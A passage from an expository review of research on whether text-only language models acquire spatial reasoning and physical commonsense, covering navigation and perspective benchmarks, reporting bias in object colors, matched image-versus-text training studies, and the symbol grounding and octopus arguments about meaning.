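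Language models are trained on far more language than a person encounters. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 40 years would take in about 730 million words, and the corpus for the text-only model Olmo 3 is roughly 10,000 times as large. A model may process many descriptions of animals that a blind person never hears, so the blind participants' limited knowledge of animal colors doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can learn from text. But a model can also answer from memory where a person would have to infer, so a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence that it understands why things look as they do.

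## Tests of spatial reasoning in text

A probe can decode the coordinates of cities from a language model's activations, but a model can contain a map and still fail to use it. The network trained on random Manhattan routes, for example, got its position wrong. To use a map, a model has to update its position after every turn, work out where things lie from another viewpoint, and find routes that nobody has described. Psychologists have long tested these abilities, and the ability to rotate shapes mentally, in people and other animals. Several research teams have now turned the tests into text.

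### A short walk, step by step

Suppose a walker at (0, 0) faces north and gets three instructions: right 2, forward 1, left 3. "Right 2" means to turn right and then take two steps. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested language models on walks like this and on an easier version with fixed directions, where "right" always means east and "forward" always means north.

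| Instruction | Heading after the turn | Position if directions turn with the walker | Position if directions never turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 2 | East | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Forward 1 | East | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Left 3 | North | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) |

To arrive at (3, 3), a model has to track both position and heading from step to step, because one wrong heading makes the positions after it wrong too.

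Describing the scene from the walker's viewpoint requires another calculation. Let $d$ be an object's position minus the walker's, and let $h = (h_x, h_y)$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction the walker faces. The vector $s = (h_y, -h_x)$ then points to the walker's right. The object lies $d\cdot h$ steps ahead and $d\cdot s$ steps to the right, with negative values meaning behind or to the left. At the end of the walk, the starting point has $d = (-3, -3)$. The walker faces north, so the starting point is three steps behind and three to the left. If the walker turned to face east, the starting point would be three steps behind and three to the right.

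The same numbers give a shortcut home, a straight line of about 4.2 steps to the southwest. The walk itself took six steps, and no instruction mentioned southwest. Rotating a shape on a grid also follows a simple rule. A quarter turn clockwise moves the symbol in row $i$ and column $j$ of a 3 × 3 grid to row $j$ and column $4-i$. None of these calculations requires sight, so a text-only model could in principle do them all.

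### The SPACE benchmark

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tests adapted from research on people and other animals. All the tests have a text version except the one about the water level in a tilted container. Five tests concern whole environments. The model receives a walk as a series of character grids, each covering the 2.5-meter square around the current position. Digits mark obstacles and free space, and letters mark landmarks. The model then has to point from one landmark to another, estimate distances, pick the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The other tests concern objects and small arrangements. In the perspective test, for example, the model has to imagine standing at the 3 in a grid of numbers, facing the 6, and give the angle to the 7.

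The table shows scores on the text versions of the multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%.

| Test | People | GPT-4o (vision-trained) | Mistral 123B (text-only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to landmarks | 66.7% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| Estimating distances | 76.5% | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Choosing the correct map | 66.7% | 46.7% | 38.3% |
| Mental rotation | 90.0% | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Taking another perspective | 75.0% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
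| Fitting pieces together | 92.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Finding symbols in a grid | 96.0% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Remembering a sequence of taps | 100.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Adding two grids | 98.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Mistral and GPT-4o could both find, remember and add symbols, but did much worse when they had to combine views into a map or transform what they had been told. They also navigated poorly, with Mistral reaching the goal in 15% of the mazes and GPT-4o in 21%. Mistral scored 20 and GPT-4o scored 27 for discovering shortcuts, on a scale where always finding the shortest route scores 100.

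Misreading the grids can explain only a small part of GPT-4o's failures. It correctly answered 91% of simple questions about the contents of the map grids and 97% of those about the perspective grids. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran this check only on GPT-4o and its predecessor, so misreading may explain more of the text-only models' failures. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, before models routinely worked through long chains of reasoning, so these scores do not describe current models.

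### Directions that turn

Newer results on walks are much better, at least for the strongest models. In Sidhu and Hockenmaier's hardest navigation task, the model must turn a list of coordinates into route instructions, and an answer counts only if every step is correct. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, scored 100% when directions were fixed but 47% when they were relative to the way the walker was facing. GPT-4o's score fell from 89% to 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-trained model, scored 100% on both versions and could also handle turns that didn't follow the grid.

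In its written reasoning, GPT-4o turned right while facing west and concluded that it was now facing east, when it should have been facing north. "Right" is east on a map with north at the top, so the model had gone back to using fixed map directions. Other models worked out the correct new heading but did not use it in the next step.

Even Gemini scored only 0.62 out of 1 when Sidhu and Hockenmaier combined several tasks. It had to follow a walk, pick out two structures from a single list of blocks, and state where one was relative to the other from its final viewpoint. It sometimes confused similar shapes or mixed up "in front of" and "behind".

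### SpatialText and the case for grounding

Everyday descriptions of space are vaguer than coordinates, so a model may fail because it misunderstands the language rather than the geometry. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) used two kinds of scene to separate these problems. People described about 100 photographs of rooms in ordinary, sometimes ambiguous language. A program generated another 80 scenes with exact relations between objects. Half of the generated descriptions left out information, so the correct response to some questions was that the answer could not be determined.

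For the descriptions written by people, the scores by type of question were as follows.

| Type of question | DeepSeek-V3.2 (text-only) | Qwen3-8B (text-only) | Gemma 2 9B (text-only) | Gemma 3 12B (vision-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the description | 91% | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| Positions of objects | 75% | 69% | 52% | 54% |
| Change of perspective | 86% | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| Alignment and visibility | 74% | 60% | 61% | 44% |
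| Planning and hypothetical changes | 77% | 65% | 55% | 60% |

Jiang and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusions that models fail at changes of perspective because they rely on which words occur together, and that the main bottleneck is a lack of grounding. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost certainly text-only, did better on changes of perspective than on the positions of objects. Gemma 3 12B, which was trained on images, did worse on changes of perspective than the smaller and older Gemma 2 9B, which was not. The study also misclassifies Qwen3-8B, the text-only counterpart of Qwen3-VL, as multimodal.

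The models did worst on descriptions written from an observer's viewpoint, where even DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 59%. But this score comes from just 46 questions, none of which required a change of perspective.

When a person lies on their back with their head to the north, their left is east, but models tended to answer west. Jiang and colleagues think this happens because "left" and "west" often appear together in text. A model could also make this mistake by starting from a map with north at the top and failing to rotate it, as GPT-4o did on its walk.

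They also argue that models can't combine relations into one coherent scene, because models scored lower on complete descriptions than on incomplete ones. But in their table for the generated scenes, models scored higher on the complete descriptions in 8 of 14 comparisons. Qwen3-8B, the best model in that table, scored 86% on complete two-dimensional scenes and 80% on incomplete ones.

### The same text with and without training on images

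Researchers can isolate the effect of training on images by giving the same text to a text-only model and its vision-trained counterpart. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* with 3,892 questions about rooms, streets, robots and games. They converted images of these scenes into detailed descriptions, with distances and angles, and removed questions that could not be answered from the descriptions.

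When the models answered without reasoning first, the vision-trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. With reasoning, they scored 45.7% and 45.0%, so the vision-trained model's advantage almost disappeared. Reasoning therefore helped the text-only model more than training on images would have. The table shows results for three of the 17 tasks. Guessing would score 50% on questions about motion and 25% on mental rotation.

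| | All questions | Motion | Change of perspective | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 83% | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B (text-only) | 38% | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 45% | 78% | 50% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (text-only) | 37% | 61% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 44% | 86% | 47% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (vision-trained) | 59% | 93% | 73% | 45% |

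With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly better than people at working out how the observer or an object had moved. Gemini 3 Flash matched people on changes of perspective too. All the models did poorly on mental rotation, and reasoning hardly helped.

Other comparisons give mixed results on whether training on images helps. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also found an advantage for vision-trained models when text described the rotation of a viewpoint. But Sidhu and Hockenmaier found no consistent pattern. On navigation, for example, Mistral's vision-trained model did better than its text-only counterpart, while Qwen's did worse.

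Training on images can still change how a model reasons about text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, calculated the direction $v$, of length 1, that separates a vision-trained model's average activations for text from those for images. While the model processed a question in text, they removed this direction from its activations $h$:

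$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

Removing selected directions from the vision-trained Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points but raised its accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing random directions didn't produce this contrast. The model therefore seems to use something it learned from combining images with text, though this needn't be anything like a picture.

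Text-only models may develop a similar representation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on comparison tasks. In this family, training on images probably strengthened a representation the model had already learned from text. Removing Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B had almost no effect, but a direction from one network may not represent anything in another.

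### Drawing with code

In all the tests so far, models answer questions about a scene they are given. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight text-only models with 8 to 34 billion parameters to produce scenes themselves. The models wrote short programs that drew on a 24 × 24 grid, using six commands for shapes such as rectangles, circles and lines.

In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and color of every shape without naming what the picture showed. For example, a prompt might ask for a red circle with a radius of 10 cells at the center without calling it a sun. Each shape's score was the area where the requested and drawn shapes overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. All eight models did this almost perfectly, with average scores from 0.93 to 0.995.

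In the layout task, the prompt named an object or a scene without specifying how to arrange it. Two vision-trained models graded the drawings from 0 to 5. One judge's average grades ranged from 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B to 3.57 for GLM-4 32B. The other judge's grades were about a point higher but ranked the eight models in the same order. When two people agreed on which of two drawings was better and a judge also preferred one, the judges agreed with the people 82% and 77% of the time.

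The inability to write drawing commands therefore can't explain the poor layouts. But the layout task also requires knowing what things look like and how to simplify them to a few hundred cells. The stricter judge gave its highest grades for dividing the canvas into colored areas (3.93) and its lowest for everyday objects (1.97). CodeLlama filled the canvas with a nearly uniform color in 12% to 27% of its attempts, depending on the type of prompt, so some of the failures weren't layouts. Without drawings by people or vision-trained models for comparison, the grades don't measure how much seeing the world would help.

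Grades also rose by an average of 0.37 when the models wrote SVG, a common format for web graphics, instead of the six custom commands, even after the team reduced the results to the same 24 × 24 cells. Nedungadi and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training data included many SVG files but not the custom commands.

To test whether the models plan a picture in advance, the team fitted a linear probe to their activations from before they wrote any code, and used it to predict how often a model would draw in each of 36 regions of the canvas. For each of two models, they split this target into the layout that the other seven models tended to draw for the same prompt and the model's own departures from that layout. The probe predicted the shared layout with an R² of 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.29 when predicting from the words of the prompt. It couldn't predict the departures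 at all. The models evidently start with a rough idea of the usual layout and settle the details as they write.

The models also keep track of what they have drawn. The team edited the coordinates in the last command of partly written programs so that a shape landed in the wrong place, then let the models continue. When the drawing would have been complete without the edit, GLM-4 32B added more shapes 85% of the time with the edit and 44% of the time without it. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 41% and 3%. Because the team edited the code and not the activations, this doesn't show that the models use the rough layout found by the probe.

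### Knowledge, input and reasoning steps

Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for models' bad drawings of everyday objects, but a weaker one for their navigation errors. Models that make these errors often state the correct heading first, and they improve quickly with training. Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained the text-only Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples with written reasoning, and its score for writing instructions with turning directions rose from 6% to 61%. Flan-T5, a text-only model with fewer than a billion parameters, reached 95% after training. The training may have taught the models a procedure they lacked, but it didn't involve images or a body.

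Another possible cause is that a language model receives a grid as one long line. Two cells that touch vertically in a grid 24 cells wide are at least 24 tokens apart. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes giving every token a row number, based on the number of line breaks before it, and a column number, based on its place in the line. The way text is split into tokens can also reduce accuracy. In the word-search puzzles of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), accuracy fell more steeply as grids grew when there were no spaces between the letters, because the tokenizer merged neighboring letters into chunks.

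The form of the input can't be the whole explanation, however, because vision-trained models have similar problems with images:

- In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61% on a set of visual spatial tasks, compared with 88% for people, and perspective was the task on which the best model fell furthest behind.
- GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a visual test of three-dimensional rotation in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), compared with about 79% for people.

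Vision-trained models sometimes perform better when spatial information is presented as text. In examples from *Theory of Space* (2026), GPT-5.2 drew noticeably better maps when it explored a world through text than through images. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested three models on pictures of the same grid, drawn with either text characters or filled squares. The models identified 84% to 91% of the cells correctly with text characters, but only 60% to 73% with filled squares.

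Models probably struggle with turns and viewpoints largely because they take too few reasoning steps. A model that answers immediately has to track every change of heading within its layers, whereas one that reasons in writing can record each new heading and read it back. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a text-only model, correctly answered about 89% of simple questions about objects but only 23% of those about viewpoints. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 points. The same kind of prompt lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller text-only model, by 16 points, so extra steps help only if the model can carry them out reliably.

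People given the same text scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. People can imagine other viewpoints, so a model's low score on this test is weak evidence that it can't. Low scores on mental rotation are stronger evidence of a limitation, because people scored 68% on Guo and colleagues' text questions, while text-only models scored far lower even with reasoning.

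## Tests of physical commonsense

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of how objects behave, how large or heavy they are, and what people can do with them. A model doesn't need this knowledge to follow a route across a grid. Adults know that a glass dropped on stone will probably break and that a pillow won't, so they rarely write such facts down. A text-only model therefore has to learn facts that are often missing from its training text.

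### Reporting bias

Most sheep are white, but writers seldom mention it. A black sheep is unusual enough to mention, and "black sheep" is also an idiom for a disreputable family member. This reporting bias also made "white elephant" more common than "gray elephant" in film subtitles.

A learner that only counts words would confuse how often people mention a thing with how common it is. If $p_c$ is the share of sheep with color $c$, and $m_c$ is how often writers state the color when they write about such a sheep, then the share of color mentions that go to $c$ is

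$$\frac{p_c\,m_c}{\sum_k p_k\,m_k}.$$

Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers state the color of 1% of the white ones and 40% of the black ones. Writers then mention the color of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% of all sheep as white and 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% as black, so 68% of the mentions are of black sheep. More text of the same kind would make the 68% figure more stable but would not bring it closer to the true 5%.

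Other text can correct the error. The idiom makes sense only if black sheep are unusual, and writers compare white hair and clouds to wool. Representing sheep as mostly white would help a model predict these sentences, even if the phrase "white sheep" is rare. Seasonal words restored the order of the months in a similar way.

Reporting bias affects some judgments more than others. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), people write about unusual events so often that models have trouble telling them from likely ones. Impossible events almost never appear in text, so models correctly give them low probabilities.

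### The typical colors of objects

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested the effect of reporting bias directly. In Google's collection of digitized books, they found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana". They asked online workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 basic colors. For 198, such as carrots, one color dominated. In the books, a color word comes before the names of these objects about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that come in any color, such as cars and shirts.

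For the one-color objects, the color word that most often preceded the object's name in books was correct only 44% of the time. The text-only models GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT did no better. Their predictions correlated more strongly with the word counts (0.63 on average) than with people's ratings (0.40). CLIP, which learned from captioned images, did better in a separate test, in which the team fitted a small network to each model's activations. The predictions for new objects had an average correlation with people's ratings of 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training.

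A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same test to much larger text-only models. The table shows how often each system chose the right color for the one-color objects.

| System (all text-only) | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books | none | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 0.4 billion | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40% |
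| GPT-3, smallest version | about 0.35 billion | 20% |
| GPT-3, third-smallest version | about 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, largest version | about 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 were scored on their best prompt for each object, while GPT-3 and PaLM had a single prompt with five solved examples. Without the examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 71% and the largest PaLM 53%, so part of the improvement came from making the task clearer. But larger models also relied less on simple word counts. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between its smallest and largest versions, while its correlation with the word counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. The team examined ten errors by the largest PaLM and found only one clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The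 others had more to do with ambiguous questions or the way Paik and colleagues had built the dataset.

Models can therefore learn the usual colors of common objects from text alone. It is less certain that the models inferred these colors. Liu and colleagues note that the counts cover only phrases of two or three words, so the models may have remembered longer passages that state the typical color.

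Choosing the most typical color is also easier than estimating how common each color is. In an example from *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025), the text-only GPT-3.5 overestimated how often sheep are black. So did GPT-4, even though it was also trained on images.

### Properties, uses and household problems

An affordance is something people can do with an object, such as wearing boots or lacing them up. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, asked text-only models whether objects, properties and affordances go together, for example whether people can wear boots, whether boots are squishy, or whether something that can shatter is rigid. They scored the models using F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true pairs it finds. A perfect score is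 1.

In matching objects to affordances, BERT scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.80. But this test requires little physical knowledge, because writers often use words such as "boots" and "wear" together. A program that always gave the most common answer for each affordance scored 0.82.

Affordances and properties are harder to connect, since few people would write that a thing must be rigid if it can shatter. When every property counted equally, BERT scored 0.25 on this task and the expert 0.67. Forbes and colleagues inferred that models would need new designs, not more data, to learn such connections. Their evidence for this was weak, because BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40 when they pooled all the pairs, and the human scores came from only 50 questions per task.

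*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tested practical knowledge. Each question gives a goal and two solutions, which often differ by only a word or two. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, for example, one solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the other replaces the trash bag with a tin can. People chose correctly 94.9% of the time. The best text-only model tested, RoBERTa, scored 77.1% after training on about 16,000 such questions. Guessing would score 50%.

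With that much training, a model could learn the habits of the people who wrote the wrong solutions. Bisk and colleagues therefore discarded questions that simple classifiers could answer from BERT's activations, which may be why BERT did worst of the three models tested, at 66.8%. But the filter could not rule out memorization. The question writers were inspired by a website of do-it-yourself instructions, and a model trained on enough of the web may have been trained on similar advice. Bisk and colleagues thought that such models might eventually do better than people.

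*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tests models on 18,736 multiple-choice questions generated from 14 templates, without giving them any practice questions. In one template, someone drops four things off a balcony, such as a pillow, a pen, a glass and a coin, and the model has to choose the one most likely to break. A version of the text-only model ALBERT had the best average across all ten topics, 31.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

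A model could answer the balcony question by associating "glass" with "break", so half of the questions ask which object is least likely to break. The smaller version of RoBERTa scored 45% overall on the questions about breaking, but its scores on the two forms differed by 90 points, so it must have answered about 90% of one form correctly and almost none of the other. The order of the objects also affected the models' accuracy, which averaged 40% when the correct object came last in the list and 9% when it came third.

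### Sizes and weights

Writers rarely state that a house is larger than a person, but they do write about people walking into houses. Forbes and colleagues use this example to show how actions can reveal relative sizes. Something that fits inside a suitcase must be smaller than the suitcase, and a boulder that people hike on must be much larger than they are.

PROST tests knowledge of physical properties such as weight and circumference by asking about their effects. In one question about weight, four objects traveling at the same speed each hit a hockey puck, and the model has to choose which sends the puck farthest. The objects are drawn from a list that ranges from a leaf to a microwave. In a question about circumference, people walk around things such as a table, a car, a house and a mountain, and the model has to choose the longest walk. Text-only models averaged 37% on weight and 25%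 on circumference. UnifiedQA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters and extra training on question answering, reached 67% on circumference but only 38% on weight.

A model could get even the score of 67% if it had learned little more than that mountains are large. PROST draws its size questions from six things, so a mountain is among the four options two-thirds of the time, and it is always the right answer when the question asks which takes the longest to walk around. *POSQA* (2023) describes a later dataset devoted to comparing object sizes.

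Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues predicted that even much more text would improve PROST scores only marginally. But the largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters, and on the color test, GPT-3 and PaLM improved most at sizes well above that.

### Minimal pairs across social and physical knowledge

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed the questions in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* to be harder to answer by association. Each item combines two minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in a small detail. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali. The first pair differs in whether Ali turns left or right, and the second in whether the piano ends up on Ali's left or right. A model gets full marks only if it gives "right" a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn, and does the opposite for "left". A model that prefers one ending regardless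 of the turn gets half marks, the same as guessing.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 text-only, open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters on a dataset of 4,374 items in 11 domains. The best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people.

| Domain | Average of the models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions, such as helping and hindering | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
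| Spatial relations, such as left and right | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

These were the easiest and hardest domains for the models. Physical relations, such as which of two objects takes up more space, were the second hardest. The differences between domains remained after the team accounted for item length and word frequency.

Some results don't fit the view that text teaches models about people but not about things. On physical dynamics, which includes telling rolling from sliding, the small model phi-1.5 did better than people. Reporting bias also doesn't explain errors about Ali's piano well, because a model can work out where the piano is from the turn, as in the navigation tests, without any writer having to state it. Many people made this kind of error too, accepting that a bakery to the north of someone is to the south once that person turns around.

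### Which tests models have solved

Large text-only models have effectively solved the color test for objects with one typical color, since most of the remaining errors Liu and colleagues examined were debatable. Leading models also seem to answer the everyday questions in PIQA well, at least in widely written languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) contains similar questions in over 100 languages, written by more than 350 researchers. State-of-the-art models did well on it overall, although some of them may have been trained on images.

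The same project offers good evidence about the cause of the remaining errors. On one set of questions, translated into 131 language varieties, accuracy differed by up to 68 percentage points between languages. The physical facts are the same in every language, so if a model can answer a question in one language but not in another, the likely problem is too little text in the second language rather than a lack of physical experience.

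It is uncertain whether current text-only, open-weight models have solved PROST and EWoK. The low scores on PROST come from models released by 2021, and those on EWoK from models released by 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Later text-only models have probably improved on EWoK's hardest kind of question, judging by DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about changes of perspective in SpatialText.

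Newer tests involve uses of objects that writers are less likely to have described. *CreativityBench* (2026) is built on more than 150,000 annotations linking 4,000 objects and their parts to properties and possible uses. Its tasks require a model to solve a problem by using an available object in an unusual way. A hypothetical example is turning a screw with a coin when no screwdriver is available. A full answer would specify that the coin's thin edge fits the slot and its width provides leverage.

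Ten leading models could often choose a plausible object, but then failed to identify the right part, what it could do or why it would work. BERT similarly had difficulty connecting properties with affordances, and *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) is another recent test of that connection. Some of the ten models were closed and may have been trained on images, so their failures can't be attributed to text-only training.

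### Matched training with and without images

CLIP differs from RoBERTa in its design and training text as well as in its use of images. For a fairer comparison, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained the same kind of network at six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text, with and without another 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks, including PIQA, were about the same. The networks trained with images did better on mazes and maps described in words, and their lead grew with network size. However, the extra text that came with the images could have caused some of the improvement.

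Wu, Wu and colleagues removed this difference in *More Than Seeing* (2026) by training both versions of each network on the same text in the same order. Wherever one version received an image, the text-only version received meaningless padding of the same length. All the tests used text alone.

The two versions again had similar average scores on general language tests. On spatial tests, the largest vision-trained version scored 44.3% and its text-only counterpart 39.9%. Averaged over the course of training, images added 5.2 percentage points on planning how to stack blocks, 3.0 on navigation and 2.9 on locating objects. On physical commonsense, which the team measured with spatial questions from PIQA, the average difference was less than 0.6 points. Scores on those questions rose strongly with network size, with or without images.

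Even in planning, the vision-trained version attempted a physically impossible step in 882 of its plans, often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it, compared with 427 for the text-only version. But the text-only version more often ended its plans too early, which gave it fewer chances to make such an error, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the vision-trained version understood blocks less well.

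This is the best evidence so far on what images add to answers about the physical world, but it comes from small networks, the largest of which uses 3 billion parameters per token. The lead on spatial tests also varied irregularly with size and was absent at one of the six sizes. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for language in general from a larger experiment, in which adding as much visual data as text hardly changed performance on text.

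Training a model on images after it has learned from text has had mixed effects. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports that more studies have found harm to performance on text than improvement. One possible reason is that models don't apply what they learn from images to text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) supports this by comparing language models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Pixtral families, before and after visual training. The vision-trained models did better on tasks given as images than on the same tasks given as text, where they failed to use their visual representations. Other models may use visual representations for text, since Zhang and colleagues made a vision-trained model worse at navigation in text by removing directions associated with images from its representations.

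## Whether language makes sensory and bodily experience unnecessary

People who say that intelligence needs senses and a body may mean any of three things: that each learner needs its own senses to acquire the structure of the world, that someone must have had senses for there to be text to learn from, or that physical tasks such as clearing a table take practice at seeing, touching and moving. A text-only model might have a rough map of Europe without ever having received an image. That map might still depend on travelers and surveyors who could see, and the model might still be unable to clear a table.

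Almost all the evidence from text-only models concerns whether a learner needs its own senses. A model that recovers the layout of cities from text shows that a learner can do without them, at least in that domain. We can infer little from this evidence about physical tasks such as clearing tables, because few of the studies connect a model to a body.

Studies of ordinary prose can't test whether the text must originate with someone who has senses, because people with senses wrote it. Artificial worlds offer a limited test. The program that wrote the sentences about the simulated city perceived nothing and worked from a list of random coordinates, yet the model still learned the map. So the text needs a reliable connection to the world it describes, and perception is one way to provide it. For the physical world, people have provided that connection with their eyes and hands, and with instruments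 they built and read.

### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters defined in the same way. Harnad proposed that some words must get their meaning through the senses, and that definitions using those words can then supply the rest. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", and pick one out at first sight.

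Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applies the symbol grounding problem to ChatGPT. He distinguishes direct sensorimotor grounding, such as learning "horse" by seeing horses, from indirect verbal grounding, such as learning "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He argues that the indirect kind depends on the direct kind. On this view, a language model has only indirect grounding, so it doesn't understand what it writes. The problem concerns content words such as "cat", which have referents, and not function words such as "if", which have only rules of use. Harnad estimates that at least 95% of the vocabulary is content words. ChatGPT is an awkward example of a text-only model, though, because the version he discusses runs on GPT-4, which was also trained on images.

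Harnad describes two versions of the Turing test. To pass T2, a machine must converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person. To pass T3, it must also interact with the things its words refer to as competently as a person does, which requires a robot. He thinks T2 is too weak because of John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese carries out the steps of a T2 program by hand and so converses in Chinese without understanding it. The argument doesn't apply to T3, because nobody can see or grasp a cat by carrying out the steps of a program on paper.

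The dictionary analogy understates what a learner can get from text. A dictionary gives each word a definition or two, while a corpus contains millions of uses, and the statistics of those uses can arrange the months in a circle. Harnad says that nobody understands how ChatGPT does what it does, and suggests that language at this scale has helpful properties, including a resemblance between statements and what they describe. But more text still doesn't give the learner any sensory contact with what the words refer to. If understanding a word requires being able to pick out its referent through the senses, a text-only model fails by definition, whatever its probe scores. Experiments can still measure how much the missing sensory connection affects everything else the model does.

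Some psychologists think sensory and bodily experience matters a great deal to how people understand concepts. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, review the theory that a person represents a concept by partly reactivating the experiences that went with it. For example, understanding "kick" involves brain areas that are also active in kicking. They argue that for a language model, the color of an apple is only "somewhere between apple, communist, sunrise, and wine".

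According to Friedrich and colleagues, the most widely accepted view even among these psychologists is now a hybrid one, in which people also use representations in a non-sensory format, depending on the task. Brain activity during reading also can't show what other kinds of mind require. People blind from birth know a good deal about color without any experience of color to reactivate.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

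In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never visited the islands taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers.

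The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a homemade coconut catapult, the octopus can respond with a vague compliment. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on language is given the language but not what the speaker intends to communicate. They conclude, in a passage Pavlick quotes, that such training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

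The octopus in the story is at a disadvantage both because it has no senses on land and because it has learned from only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears. A model trained on web text has processed many accounts of bears, sticks, ropes and weapons, so it may give usable advice even if it cannot recognize a bear. The islander's emergency is therefore a poor test of whether such a model grasps meaning.

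Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments has held up less well. They imagined a model that receives a large body of text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words belong to which pictures, and thought it could not answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. The later experiments that matched photographs with category names without using any known pairs fall far short of counting jumping dogs, and a separate program did the matching. But they show that text and pictures share enough structure to connect some words to the right things without such pairs.

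Pavlick objects to the definition itself because it combines two requirements, communicative intent and contact with the world, that have separate justifications. Someone who invents a notation to work out a problem means something by its symbols, even if they don't plan to show them to anyone. Many linguists and cognitive scientists therefore think that a symbol's meaning comes largely from its role in internal computation. On this view, the octopus doesn't need to know what the islanders intend. If the view is wrong, giving the octopus a camera still wouldn't solve its problem, because a camera adds perception but not intent.

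### Meaning as a place in a structure

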